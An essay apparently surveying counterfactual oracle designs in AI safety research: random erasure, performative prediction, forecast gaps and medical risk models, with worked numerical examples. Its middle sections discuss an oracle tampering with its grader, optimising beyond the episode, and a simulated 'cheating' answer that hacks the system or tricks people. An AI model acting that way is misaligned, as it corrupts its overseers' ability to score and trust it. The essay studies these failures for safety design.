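In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman, an independent systems researcher, proposes an oracle that never hides an answer from real people. The system has two models of the world. It builds the first, the learning world, from observations of what has really happened. It uses what it has learned to build the second, the planning world, in which people always see a blank screen. The system finds the answer that would best predict events in the planning world and shows it to people in the actual world.

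This is practical because people get an answer every time and never see a blank screen that might tempt them to ask again. The people in the planning world could still be tempted. Holtman notes that the answers become harder to interpret if those people routinely consult a second oracle.

The design loses the check on its answers, because the system has to predict how people behave in front of a blank screen, but blank screens never occur in its record of observations. Armstrong and O'Rourke's random erasures supply these observations. Holtman describes these erasures as a kind of exploration action, which a learning system takes partly to find out what will happen.

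The system could be badly wrong about the company's profit when there is no forecast. Suppose it has seen many forecasts and has correctly worked out that profit is 4.2 + 0.6o whenever people read o. If it treats a blank screen like a forecast of zero, it will answer 4.2. The true answer is 6, because a forecast of zero profit puts people off and a blank screen doesn't. Both answers fit every observation in the record, but a single real erasure would show which is right.

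Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that told them no more about the present question than a blank screen would. This might work well for a share price that few people are thinking about. But someone who asked about a company and got no answer knows that the question is still open, like the regulator who sends in the auditors. Someone who asked about wheat and got an answer is not in that position, so unrelated answers are better evidence about a world in which nobody asked about the company than about one in which someone asked and got no answer.

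Other designs that rely on hypothetical answers have the same weakness. Heitzig lists as an open question how to estimate reactions to reports the oracle didn't make, since outcomes test only the report it did make. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe training that involves estimating how probable an event would be if the system gave various answers, and write that ensuring accurate evaluation of these counterfactuals "remains an open problem". Keeping a small number of real erasures alongside Holtman's planning world would at least reveal large errors, but readers would again occasionally see a blank screen instead of an answer.

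### Whether training produces a predictor of the intended world

Choosing a world doesn't guarantee that the trained system will predict it. Suppose engineers train an oracle on old records that its answers didn't influence. A system that predicts what will happen and a system that predicts what would happen without readers give the same answers on all of these records. They differ only once people start reading the answers. For the company, one would then predict 10.5 and the other 6.

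Random erasure during use can tell them apart, which is the best reason to think that the answers will mean what the designers intended. Suppose the system tries to predict what will actually happen. It can't foresee the random draw, so it looks for an answer that matches the average outcome:

o = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6o) + 0.01 × 6

The solution is about 10.39. But whenever an erasure happens, the company earns 6, so the answer is wrong by 4.39, and training pushes it down towards 6. This is an example of Christiano's argument about unpredictable draws. The protection is statistical, however, so if a fault affects one question in 10,000 and erasures occur 1% of the time, the fault will show up in training only about once per million questions.

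Good answers in training also don't show what the system is trying to do. Wei Dai raised this as a problem of inner alignment, the problem of making a trained system pursue the objective that its designers trained it on. One system might try to bring its answer close to the true outcome, while another tries to minimise the error that the grading machine records. The two behave identically until they can tamper with the machine. Dai later added that even the first system might try to change the outcome to fit its answer. Designers want a system that acts as if it had no influence on the outcome, and Dai thought this was a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

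The system might also optimise for more than the current episode, in which case the number people read may no longer be its estimate of E(F | E). A commenter called Ofer described a training method that could produce a more far-sighted system. It leaves a system unchanged after a success and scrambles all its parameters after a failure. Over a long time, the systems that survive will be those that make their own future successes likely, by whatever means. Christiano replied that this method optimises total performance across episodes, whereas most common algorithms are known to optimise reward within each episode, at least roughly. Ofer eventually agreed that the argument doesn't seem to apply to common practical methods.

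Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, still found the failure plausible because far-sighted systems might be easier to find through training, even if nothing rewards them for looking ahead. Dai answered that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a system's parameters to reduce its current error, should gradually remove any far-sightedness that makes the current answer worse. This seems right when far-sightedness reduces accuracy on questions sampled in training. But training creates no pressure to remove it if it affects the system's behavior only in situations that the erased questions never cover.

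Rubi and Johannes offer a more hopeful argument from simplicity. A system that maximises its score must estimate the probabilities and then work out what to report. A system that just reports its estimates skips the second step, and under a proper scoring rule it does equally well in training. Training may therefore favour honesty. The oracle would then report its actual estimates, but that wouldn't determine which world those estimates are about.

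Bengio and colleagues give a more formal reply to worries about hidden goals. They group possible predictors by how well they fit the training data and argue that dangerous ones are rare in every group, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is then at most the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, multiplied by the factor by which training might increase that share. They expect this factor to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The argument covers harm from coordinated errors but not mistakes that come from a lack of data. A predictor with no hidden goals could still treat a blank screen as a forecast of zero and give readers the wrong profit for every company.

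## How far the answer can be from what happens once it is read

Suppose that training has worked, and the oracle correctly answers that a company will earn 6 if nobody sees a forecast. The answer then goes to people who can react to it. The gap is the difference between the outcome one should expect after they have read the answer and the outcome that the answer states:

gap = f(o) − o

For this company the gap is 7.8 − 6 = 1.8. Nothing in the design limits the gap, because the reward never depends on what happens after people read an answer. A commenter in the thread *problems with counterfactual oracles* objected that the predictions can therefore become arbitrarily wrong, depending partly on how many people look at them. Another hoped that the effects would stay small, since the oracle isn't looking for self-fulfilling prophecies. This hope is partly justified, because an oracle that isn't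 rewarded for influence has no reason to prefer the answer that causes the biggest reaction. But people choose the questions, and they often ask about things they intend to act on.

### Which questions have a gap

Reading an astronomical forecast does not change what it predicts. The article *Self-fulfilling prophecy* quotes the sociologist Robert Merton, who observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not influence its orbit. Predicting an eclipse does not affect it either, so f(o) is the same for every o, and the oracle's answer is as accurate after people read it as before. Merton contrasted the comet with a bank that collapsed because of a rumour that it was insolvent.

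A question is self-fulfilling if a higher forecast leads to a higher outcome. Share prices often behave like this. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant it thinks is likely to default, which makes default more likely. A question is self-defeating if a higher forecast leads to a lower outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American school districts that predict which students will fail to graduate and then help the ones at high risk.

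It can be hard to predict which way people will react. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, points out that a confident election forecast can reinforce the favourite's lead, but can also make the favourite's supporters complacent and motivate the other side.

Knowing the direction isn't enough to work out the gap either. A simple model helps here. Let o₀ be the outcome if nobody reads a forecast, let m be the forecast that would leave the outcome unchanged, and let k be the effect of raising the forecast by one unit. Then

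f(o) = o₀ + k(o − m)

The counterfactual oracle answers o₀, so the gap is k(o₀ − m). For the company, k is 0.6 and m is 3, because a forecast of 3 would leave the profit at 6. The gap is therefore 0.6 × (6 − 3) = 1.8. We can think of m as roughly what people already expected. If the oracle confirms that expectation, there is no gap, even if people would react strongly to a different number. The gap is largest for surprising answers, which are the ones that make an oracle worth having.

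The gap also depends on how many people read the answer. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert whose navigation system recommends a small country road, which then fills up. Suppose the country road takes 30 minutes if nobody hears the forecast, the main road takes 40, and every hundred extra drivers add two minutes to the country road. If one driver hears "30 minutes" and takes the country road, the trip takes about a second longer than forecast. If a thousand drivers do, it takes 50 minutes.

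People also need time to react. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, traffic settles into a new pattern within hours, while loan applicants may take years to adapt to a bank's model. The gap between an answer and what happens after people read it could therefore be small next week and large next year.

A large gap is sometimes the goal. If a student has a 40% chance of graduating when nobody reads the forecast, and a warning leads to tutoring that raises the chance to 70%, the school has a good result even though the answer is 30 points below the student's actual chance. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) makes the corresponding point about forecasts that do come true: people can always find calibrated ones, but these aren't always desirable.

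### The company experiment

The rule for the company's profit comes from an experiment in Armstrong's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). There are 26 invented companies, named A to Z. Each company's profit varies randomly around its own average with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages run from 23 for A down to −2 for Z. A small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, forecasts the profit of a randomly chosen company. As before, the profit F that the program draws for a company becomes 0.7F + 0.6o once people read the forecast o. The network learns only from the erased forecasts.

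Armstrong plotted the mean squared error of the erased forecasts and of the forecasts that people read against the number of erased episodes. The error starts lower for the forecasts that people read, although the network never learns from them. People's reactions pull the profit towards whatever the network has forecast, even if the forecast is a wild guess. For example, a network that answers 0 for every company is wrong by F when nobody reads the forecast but by only 0.7F when people do, which would give mean squared errors of about 168 and 82.

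Training then reduces the error on erased forecasts, while the error on read forecasts never falls below a certain minimum. Armstrong's description doesn't put a number on this minimum, but a short calculation from the rule does. A fully trained network answers with the company's average profit, μ. Once people have read that, the company earns 1.3μ on average, so the gap is 0.3μ. The forecast for company A is 6.9 too low, and only a company with an average profit of zero gets a forecast that stays right. The expected squared error for one company is

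0.09μ² + 0.49

where the 0.49 comes from the random variation in profit. The average of μ² over the 26 companies is 166.5, so the remaining squared error is about 15.5. A typical forecast is thus wrong by almost 4 after people read it.

More training wouldn't close the gap, because the network learns only from erased forecasts. For the company with F = 6, the network could close the gap by answering with the self-confirming prediction, 10.5, but it would then be wrong by 4.5 on every erased forecast.

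### Four simulated oracles

In 2019 Armstrong compared the counterfactual oracle with three other designs in a second simulation. Each oracle gives a number o between −5 and 5 and tries to minimise its squared error. The expected outcome is

f(o) = 2o + 2 if o is at most −1

f(o) = o + 1 if o is between −1 and 1

f(o) = −o²/2 + 19o/6 − 2/3 if o is at least 1

This curve has two self-confirming predictions, −2 and 4. Only 4 is stable, meaning that an oracle that starts nearby and keeps correcting itself will end up there. The outcome also varies randomly around f(o), with a standard deviation of 0 when the answer o is below −2.5, 1 when o is between −2.5 and 1, and o when o is above 1. Armstrong also made answers in a tiny region around 2.5 count as "cheating", which stands for hacking the system or tricking people and gets a perfect score.

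| Oracle | How it chooses | Where it ends up | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deluded | Assumes its answers have no effect and gives the average of past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth | Tries the 11 whole numbers, then keeps the one with the smallest error | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 |
| High-bandwidth | Does the same with 101 numbers | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |
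| Counterfactual | Learns only from erased answers, which are one in ten | 1 | 1 if erased, 2 if read |

The last figure is calculated from the curve. When people read the answer 1, the expected outcome is f(1) = 2, so the gap is 1. The squared gap and the random variation each contribute 1 to the squared error. If someone then announced 2 as a corrected forecast, the expected outcome would be about 3.67, and further corrections would lead to 4.

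Of the four oracles, only the counterfactual one is not misled by its own influence and has no incentive to use it. Its answer is also surprisingly accurate after people read it. The deluded oracle usually reaches an answer with no gap, but its squared error is eight times as large because announcing 4 makes the outcome so unpredictable. Armstrong drew the curve to bring out these behaviours, so the percentages don't show how often they would occur with real questions.

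The meaning of the counterfactual answer depends on what people see after an erasure. In the simulation, they see the number 0 rather than a blank screen, so the oracle answers f(0) = 1. If they had seen a 3 instead, the oracle would have answered f(3), about 4.33, and the outcome after people read that would have been about 3.67, making the gap negative.

The other designs also give answers that differ from what happens. The low-bandwidth oracle chooses −3 in about half of the runs, although the expected outcome is then −4, because the world becomes perfectly predictable at that point. A coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the same effect in a milder form. Suppose the probability of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. If people treat silence like a forecast of 50%, a counterfactual oracle answers 70%, and the true probability becomes 74%.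 The self-confirming prediction is 75%. But an oracle scored on answers people read does best by announcing about 83%, which makes the true probability about 77%. Its forecast is off by almost 7 points, compared with 4 for the counterfactual oracle.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which forecasters who maximise a proper scoring rule are often wrong by more than 5 to 10%. It also explains that without an upper limit on the error, the true probability could be far above or below the reported one, and nobody could draw a useful conclusion from the report.

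### When the gap has a limit

The usual way to limit reactions is a condition called sensitivity, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced. Let D(o) be the probability distribution of outcomes after people read o. It is ε-sensitive if, for any two answers o and o′,

W₁(D(o), D(o′)) ≤ ε · |o − o′|

W₁ is the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, W₁ is the least average distance the earth has to move to turn one pile into the other. The expected outcomes of the two distributions can't differ by more than W₁, so changing the forecast by one unit changes f by at most ε.

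Perdomo and colleagues then prove that repeatedly retraining a model on the outcomes its previous version produced converges to a single stable model if ε is below a threshold, which depends on the shape of the error measure. For an oracle that announces one number and minimises squared error, the threshold is 1, and the stable answer is a self-confirming prediction. At or above the threshold, retraining can fail to converge. The company has a sensitivity of 0.6, which is why the answers of the two labs' oracles settled at 10.5. The bank in the same discussion had a sensitivity of 1.5, and a small difference at the start determined whether it had a calm month or a run.

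It would be natural to conclude that a counterfactual answer is reliable when ε is below 1 and unreliable above it. That would be a mistake, because the threshold is about repeated revision, and people read a counterfactual answer only once. The gap after one reading obeys a different inequality. For any forecast m,

|gap| ≤ ε · |o − m| + |f(m) − o|

The first term is an upper bound on the effect of announcing o instead of m. The second is the difference in effect between announcing m and announcing nothing. If some m has the same effect as announcing nothing, the second term is zero, and the gap is at most ε times the distance between the answer and m. For the company, this bound is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, which is exactly the actual gap.

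Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank-run example shows how little the threshold of 1 has to do with the gap. If a newspaper's AI announces that the probability of a run is p, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three predictions are self-confirming (10%, 60% and 90%), and the sensitivity rises above 1 near 60%. Repeated revision would move a forecast of 59% down to 10% and a forecast of 61% up to 90%. But after a single reading, no forecast is wrong by more than about 8 points.

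*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) studies forecasts that give a set of outcomes meant to contain the true one with a chosen probability once retraining has settled. It measures sensitivity, L, by how much the probability of any event can change in response to the forecast. If L is 1 or more, no method with a limited amount of data can guarantee that chosen probability in every possible environment, unless it sometimes gives the useless answer that anything could happen. If L is below 1, the guarantee is possible, but the data required grow in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so L = 0.5 requires four times as much data as L = 0, and L = 0.9 requires a hundred times as much.

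The proof compares two environments. In one, the true probability is always slightly higher than the announced one, and in the other it is always slightly lower. The two look almost identical at every step, but repeatedly revising the announced probability to match the true one moves it close to 1 in the first and close to 0 in the second. This makes a self-confirming prediction hard to find. In either environment, though, the gap is too small to matter to someone who reads a counterfactual answer once.

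The gap can be large even when the sensitivity is low, if publishing any forecast has a different effect from publishing none. Suppose a new disease would infect 1,000 people if the health ministry published nothing, but any official forecast would frighten people into staying at home, so that only 400 fell ill. The sensitivity is zero because all forecasts have the same effect, but the gap is 400 − 1,000 = −600. Perdomo and colleagues' condition compares one model with another, so it leaves out the difference between publishing a forecast and publishing nothing.

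Sudden thresholds in people's behaviour can also put the answer far from what happens. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, an event is certain to happen if the forecast is below 50% and certain not to happen otherwise. No forecast can confirm itself, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0% and 100% forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise warns that predictions can quickly become unstable when reactions are discontinuous. A counterfactual oracle still has a definite answer. If the event would happen without a forecast, the oracle answers 100%, people read the answer, and the event doesn't happen. Evacuations can work like this, since people either leave or stay.

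These bounds are hard to use mainly because nobody knows ε for the questions people would want to ask. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a real-world dataset of how outcomes respond to different models. Researchers invent the reactions, sometimes adding them to real data. More recently, *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) defines sensitivity by how much the prediction error changes between two distributions. This is closer to what a reader cares about, but someone would still have to estimate it.

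### When only the ranking has to survive

Someone choosing between options may not need accurate numbers. An investor who wants the most profitable company can still use forecasts that are all 30% too low, if the company with the highest forecast is still the most profitable after everyone has read the forecasts.

Armstrong's 2017 paper has a condition for this, which he calls being top-answer-preserving. An oracle picks one answer o from a list, and R(o) measures how well that answer turns out. The question is top-answer-preserving if the same answer comes first in both of these comparisons:

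- E(R(o) | no answer), the expected result for each o if the oracle announces nothing
- E(R(o) | o), the expected result for each o if the oracle announces that o

Armstrong used the condition to say when a low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people always read, behaves much like a counterfactual one. The same condition can equally well test whether the counterfactual oracle's top choice is still a good one after people hear about it.

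Another of his experiments shows both results. A network is given a random list of 14 of the 26 companies and predicts which of them will be most profitable. Being named in the announcement adds 10 to the profit of companies A, C, E and so on, and subtracts 10 from the profit of B, D, F and so on. Without any announcement, A earns 23 on average, B earns 22 and C earns 21.

If A is on the list, the question passes. A is the best company when the oracle says nothing, and naming it raises its profit to 33, more than any other company would earn if named. The unread forecast of 23 is wrong by 10, but an investor who relies on it still picks the right company. If the list contains B and C but not A, the question fails. B is the best company when the oracle says nothing, but naming B reduces its profit to 12, while naming C would raise C's profit to 31. An investor who buys B after hearing it named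 gets 12, when C would have earned 21 even without being named.

Armstrong's test compares what each company would earn if it were the one named, but an investor who has heard "X" needs to know how X and Y compare once X has been named. Suppose X would earn 10 and Y would earn 9 without an announcement, naming X would raise X to 12, and naming Y would raise Y to 15. The question fails the test, yet an investor who hears "X" is right to choose it, as long as Y still earns 9. In a different case, where naming X raises X to 12 and its supplier Y to 13, the question can pass the test even though the investor would do better with Y.

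A rough limit on how much people's reactions can change the results is often enough to show that the leading option will stay ahead. If an announcement can't change any option's result by more than G, an option that leads by more than 2G will still lead afterward. The country road was 10 minutes faster than the main road, so it stays faster until about 500 drivers follow the advice.

The loss from failing to preserve the top answer can also be very small. *Confirmed Selective Oracle* describes an oracle that picks one of 1,000 stocks. It might be able to find the best performer if nobody knew the answer, but because people react to the answer, the stock it names can only reach the top ten, which would still satisfy most investors.

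### Measuring the gap

Armstrong suggested in 2019 that the oracle itself could help. One asks it for two predictions from the same history h, one assuming an erasure and one without that assumption, and compares

E(F | h, E) with E(F | h)

A large difference between the oracle's answers with and without the assumption of erasure is a warning that the prediction could be manipulative. But to produce the second answer, the oracle has to search for a self-confirming prediction, which the design exists to avoid. Even if people never see that answer, they have to run a system that searches for it and show the result to somebody or something to make the comparison.

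The comparison also gives the wrong size for the gap. For the company, it gives 10.5 − 6 = 4.5, but the gap is 1.8. If reactions are linear, multiplying the difference by 1 − k gives the correct gap (0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8), but this requires already knowing k. The comparison is even less reliable when there are several self-confirming predictions. In the newspaper's bank-run example, the probability of a run is 30% if no one reads the prediction and about 25% if people read that figure, so the gap is about −5 points. The oracle's second prediction could be 10%, 60% or 90%, so the comparison could suggest a gap of −20, +30 or +60 points.

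Past answers are a safer source, because people have read most of them and can record the outcomes. It is usually hard to tell from such records what caused what. *Price as Focal Point* describes a market that gives outcome A an 85% probability, after which B happens. The forecast may have been poor, or it may have changed people's behaviour, and ordinary data don't contain the counterfactual needed to tell which. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that seasons, policies and markets change outcomes at the same time as the predictions do.

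Random erasures make it possible to compare answers that people read with answers that nobody sees. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that randomising predictions is one way to make their effect on outcomes identifiable, provided the predictions are recorded. For a counterfactual oracle, the average gap is the mean of F − o over the answers people read, minus its mean over the erased answers. Because the erasures are random, outside events affect both groups alike. The designers must keep the outcomes of read answers out of the oracle's training, or it will start to learn how its readers react.

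This gives only an average, in which positive and negative gaps cancel. The designers would therefore have to compare similar questions, and if erasures are rare, there will be few to compare. If erasures hide 1% of 10,000 answers and outcomes typically vary by 10 around their expected values, the mean of the 100 erased cases is uncertain by about 1, so an average gap much smaller than 2 would be hard to detect. People's reactions may also change over time. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a review, mentions a model in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust in the forecaster, which changes how strongly they react.

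Raising the erasure rate would improve the estimates, but readers would get fewer answers. Medical risk scores pose the same dilemma, because they prompt doctors to treat patients, which changes the outcomes the scores predict. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes withholding the scores from some patients and updating the model on data from that group. If the group is too small, the new scores will be inaccurate, but every patient added to it goes without a score that might have helped. The paper concedes that the practice seems "ethically tenuous", but argues that the alternatives make the scores inaccurate for everyone.

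Modelling people's behaviour doesn't require withholding anything, but such models are hard to check. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026) cites a review of COVID-19 models that include people's reactions. Of the studies reviewed, 68% fitted their models to observed data, but only 25% compared their forecasts with what then happened. Models that fit the same data about equally well can also imply different courses for the epidemic, so a good fit to past reactions doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how far the next answer will be from what happens once it is read.

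## Whether the answer describes the wrong world, and how a reader could still act on it

For the company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the oracle's answer turns out to be 1.8 too low once people have read it. One could treat this as an ordinary forecasting error and try to correct for it. Heitzig thinks that something more basic has gone wrong, because the reader has asked about a situation they aren't in. The argument has three steps:

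1. Anyone who has read the answer knows that the assumption "nobody reads the answer" is false.
2. The outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe.
3. Therefore the answer describes the wrong world.

Heitzig adds that readers were never in the other world, since they knew when they asked that they would read the reply. The commenter who warned that answers could become arbitrarily wrong after people read them was worried about accuracy, and evidence that the gap is small would settle that worry. Heitzig's objection is about relevance, since an accurate account of somebody else's situation may still not help readers in their own.

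### What someone who has to act needs to know

The doubt is older than the counterfactual oracle. Patrik Hoyer, of the University of Helsinki, put it to Judea Pearl on Pearl's blog. Hoyer (2006), in *The meaning of counterfactuals*, argued that people, businesses and governments only ever face decisions about how to act, and that what they want to know is

P(future | do(action), see(context))

Someone making a decision wants to know how likely each outcome is if they act in a certain way, given what they have observed. That concerns the world they are in, so why would they want to know what would have happened in a different world?

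Pearl replied that the formula is ambiguous when the action affects the context. Suppose a river stands at 3 metres, and opening a sluice lowers it by 1 metre. An engineer who sees 3 metres and then opens the sluice should expect 2. But in Pearl's notation, P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of y if one does x and then observes z. A river that still stands at 3 metres after the sluice is opened would otherwise have stood at 4. If the model has only one variable for the river's level, the engineer's situation has to be described with a counterfactual, which Pearl writes as P(y_x | z). The two expressions agree whenever the action has no effect on z.

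Pearl also conceded that the confusion disappears in a model that dates its variables, because this morning's level and this afternoon's level are then two different things. So the reply explains why a certain notation is useful, and it leaves Hoyer's main point standing. Someone who has read an oracle's answer o and is about to act needs

E(F | do(a), o)

which is the expected outcome if they take action a after reading o. The oracle gives them E(F | E), the expected outcome if nobody reads anything. That number is worth having only if it helps them to estimate the one they need.

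### How well the three steps hold up

Heitzig's first step is correct, but the addition to it goes a little too far. In Armstrong's design, someone who asks a question may have a 1% chance of seeing a blank screen, and the two worlds are identical until the draw, so the person could have ended up in the erasure world. Once they have read the answer, however, they know they didn't.

The second step fails for eclipses and comets. Even where it holds, "what the reader comes to believe" can affect the outcome in two different ways. A mayor who reads a flood forecast in private can affect the outcome only by acting on it, and hasn't yet decided what to do. Building that decision into the forecast would mean assuming the very thing the mayor wanted help deciding. In Heitzig's own example, by contrast, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. They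 may invest more or less because of it, and she has no say in that.

This difference matters for the last step. People who are still deciding have several possible futures, so it is misleading to call the erasure world "wrong", as if there were one right world that the oracle should have described instead. In one of those futures, they do whatever they would have done without an answer. The mayor can bring that future about by ignoring the forecast, so for the mayor the answer describes the result of an available option. The founder has no such option, because she can't make her investors forget what they have read. Heitzig's objection is therefore much stronger against answers that go to a crowd than against answers that go to one person who controls the response.

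### A forecast of what happens if nobody responds

Suppose that the oracle tells the mayor there is a 30% chance of a flood that will cause a loss of 10 million if nobody warns the town. An evacuation costs 1 million and would prevent 80% of the loss, because people could take their vehicles, animals and goods with them. (The figures count property only.) The expected costs are

do nothing: 0.3 × 10 = 3 million

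evacuate: 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 million

The mayor should evacuate the town, because doing so saves 1.4 million on average after the cost of evacuating. Evacuation cuts the expected flood loss from 3 million to 0.6 million, so the oracle's answer is 2.4 million too high. This gap is welcome, as it was for the student whose warning led to tutoring, because it is the benefit of the evacuation before subtracting its cost.

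A forecast that allowed for the mayor's response would be less useful here. If the oracle announced an expected loss of 0.6 million because it expected the mayor to evacuate, the mayor couldn't tell from that figure why an evacuation was needed. The forecast might not even come true. Suppose the mayor takes any announced figure as the expected loss without an evacuation, and evacuates if 80% of it is more than 1 million, so the figure must exceed 1.25 million. Announcing 3 million then leads to an evacuation and a loss of 0.6 million, while announcing 0.6 million leads to no evacuation and an expected loss of 3 million. No single figure would come true once announced. Heitzig prefers to have the oracle report a set of values, but every set that qualifies still includes the baseline, which is the outcome expected if the oracle declines to answer.

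The baseline isn't enough for a decision, though. If r is the share of the loss that an evacuation prevents, evacuating is worthwhile when

0.3 × 10 × r > 1

or in other words when r is more than a third. At 80% the evacuation is a good idea. At 20% it brings the total expected cost to 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4 million, which is worse than doing nothing. The oracle's answer is the same in both cases, because nobody evacuates in the world that it describes. The mayor has to get r from somewhere else, such as records of earlier evacuations, unless the town arranged in advance for some erasures to trigger one.

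Townspeople may also misjudge the decision afterwards, because in 70% of cases there is no flood and the town has spent 1 million for nothing. Hoyer's letter uses an example to show why this is no reason to blame the mayor. A player has to bet a dollar of the team's money on whether two dice will both show six, and sensibly bets that they won't. If both dice then show six, the other bet would have won, but any reasonable teammate would still thank the player for the choice.

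### What the two worlds have in common

So far the mayor has used the answer as a description of one option. The answer is also evidence about the present, because the two worlds share the same past up to the draw. A 30% chance of disaster indicates that something is wrong with the rainfall, the soil or the river defences, and the mayor can use this to predict what will happen in the actual world.

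With b for the background facts, the prediction that the reader needs is

E(F | do(a), o) = Σ P(b | o) · E(F | do(a), o, b)

where the sum runs over the possible backgrounds. The oracle's answer helps with the first factor, the probability of each background. The second factor is the expected result of the action against a given background, including the reactions of anyone else who has read o, and the answer says nothing about it. For the mayor with the forecast in a drawer, nobody else has read o, so the second factor depends only on the action and the background.

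Unfortunately very different backgrounds can lead to the same answer. Suppose there are two possible reasons for the mayor's 30%. Heavy rain may make the river overflow its banks, or a weak dam upstream may burst. Besides evacuating, the town could spend 1 million on releasing water from the reservoir behind the dam. If the dam is the problem, this lowers the chance of a flood from 30% to 2%. If rain is the problem, it adds water to a river that is already too high, and the chance of a flood rises to 60%. An evacuation prevents 80% of the loss in a slow flood but only 20% if the dam bursts, since most of that loss is buildings. The expected costs in millions are:

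| Reason for the 30% | Do nothing | Evacuate | Release water |
|---|---|---|---|
| River may overflow | 3.0 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| Dam may burst | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

The oracle's answer matches the first column, where the two rows are identical, but the best response depends on the other columns. A mayor who thinks both reasons are equally likely should evacuate, at an average cost of 2.5 million. Knowing the reason would let the mayor always choose the best response, which would lower the average cost to 1.4 million. Finding out the reason is therefore worth 1.1 million, almost as much as the evacuation saves when rain is the problem.

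The obvious remedy is to ask the oracle more questions. One erasure can cover several of them, so the mayor could ask for the river's highest level, the pressure on the dam and the expected damage all at once. It would be better still to ask whether the dam has a crack in it today. That was settled before the draw, and reading the answer can't change it, so Heitzig's second step fails and there is no gap. Somebody would have to inspect the dam after an erasure to score the oracle's answer, but that is much easier than waiting for a flood. Questions about causes that already exist are probably the safest way to learn from a counterfactual oracle, although the reader still has to work out what will happen next.

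### Untreated risk in medicine

Doctors face the mayor's problem every day. They want to know how a patient will fare so they can choose a treatment, but the treatment will change how the patient fares. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1987 warning that "prognosis cannot be divorced from contemplated medical action". It recommends predicting the outcome under each treatment the doctor is considering, including no treatment, which amounts to Hoyer's formula.

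"Risk" can mean several things here, and the resulting numbers can differ widely. In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) used the records of 2,045 Dutch patients who began dialysis between 1997 and 2007, of whom 749 later received a new kidney. They estimated that if nobody performed transplants, between 59% and 62% of 50-year-olds on the most common kind of dialysis would die within ten years. With transplants as available as they had been in recent years, about 43% would die. The chance of dying before getting a transplant was about 34%. They argue that only the figure for a world without transplants can inform the decision to give one, because the others are based on the assumption that doctors will keep deciding as they did in the past.

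A counterfactual oracle would give the wrong one of these numbers. If an erasure hides its answer, the doctor sees a blank screen and treats the patient as usual, which may include a transplant. The oracle's best answer is therefore about 43%. A doctor who took that for the risk without a transplant would underestimate the risk by 16 to 19 percentage points. Erasure removes only the effect of the answer, so the oracle's baseline still includes everything people would have done without it.

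Doctors and researchers nearly made this mistake with pneumonia. A model from the 1990s predicted which patients were likely to die, and the plan was to treat those at low risk at home. As the 2024 paper recounts, the model assigned a low risk to patients who also had asthma. Earlier patients with asthma had done well because hospitals had given them intensive care, which new patients would have lost if they had been sent home.

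The mayor could fall into the same trap. Suppose that volunteers watch the river and, without any help from an oracle, would get the town evacuated in time for 80% of floods. The expected loss after an erasure is then

0.3 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10) = 1.08 million

A mayor who reads "1.08 million" may decide the danger is modest and send the volunteers home, which would raise the expected loss to 3 million.

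Even a treatment that starts long after the forecast can distort it. Sperrin, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop-in*, studied the records of 2.97 million patients in England who weren't yet taking statins, drugs that help prevent heart attacks and strokes. About 6% of them started later. The researchers compared a model that ignored this with one that weighted patients differently to estimate the risk if nobody had started. If doctors prescribed statins to everyone with a predicted ten-year risk above 10%, the first model would select 22.6% of patients and the second 26.2%, a difference of more than 100,000 people in this group alone. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, point out that doctors who offer treatment to people with high predicted risks implicitly assume that these are risks without treatment.

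Looking only at people who happened to go untreated doesn't help. PREDICT, a model built from the records of over 400,000 patients in New Zealand, gives a certain woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing the entry for medication to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. As van Geloven and colleagues explain in their 2024 paper, this is no reason for her to stop taking the medication. Past episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, probably led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the patients' risk. A similar misreading occurred during the COVID-19 pandemic. A study of 17 million adults in the UK associated smoking with a lower risk of death after adjusting for lung disease and other conditions, some of which smoking causes. Policy-makers at first took this to mean that smoking was protective,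 and France almost left smokers out of its measures to shield vulnerable people.

Random erasure protects an oracle from this error only as far as reading the answer is concerned, because the draw determines who gets an answer, not who gets a treatment. Even with a perfectly designed oracle, doctors still have to work out for themselves why untreated patients did well or badly.

### Forecasts that stay right for the wrong reason

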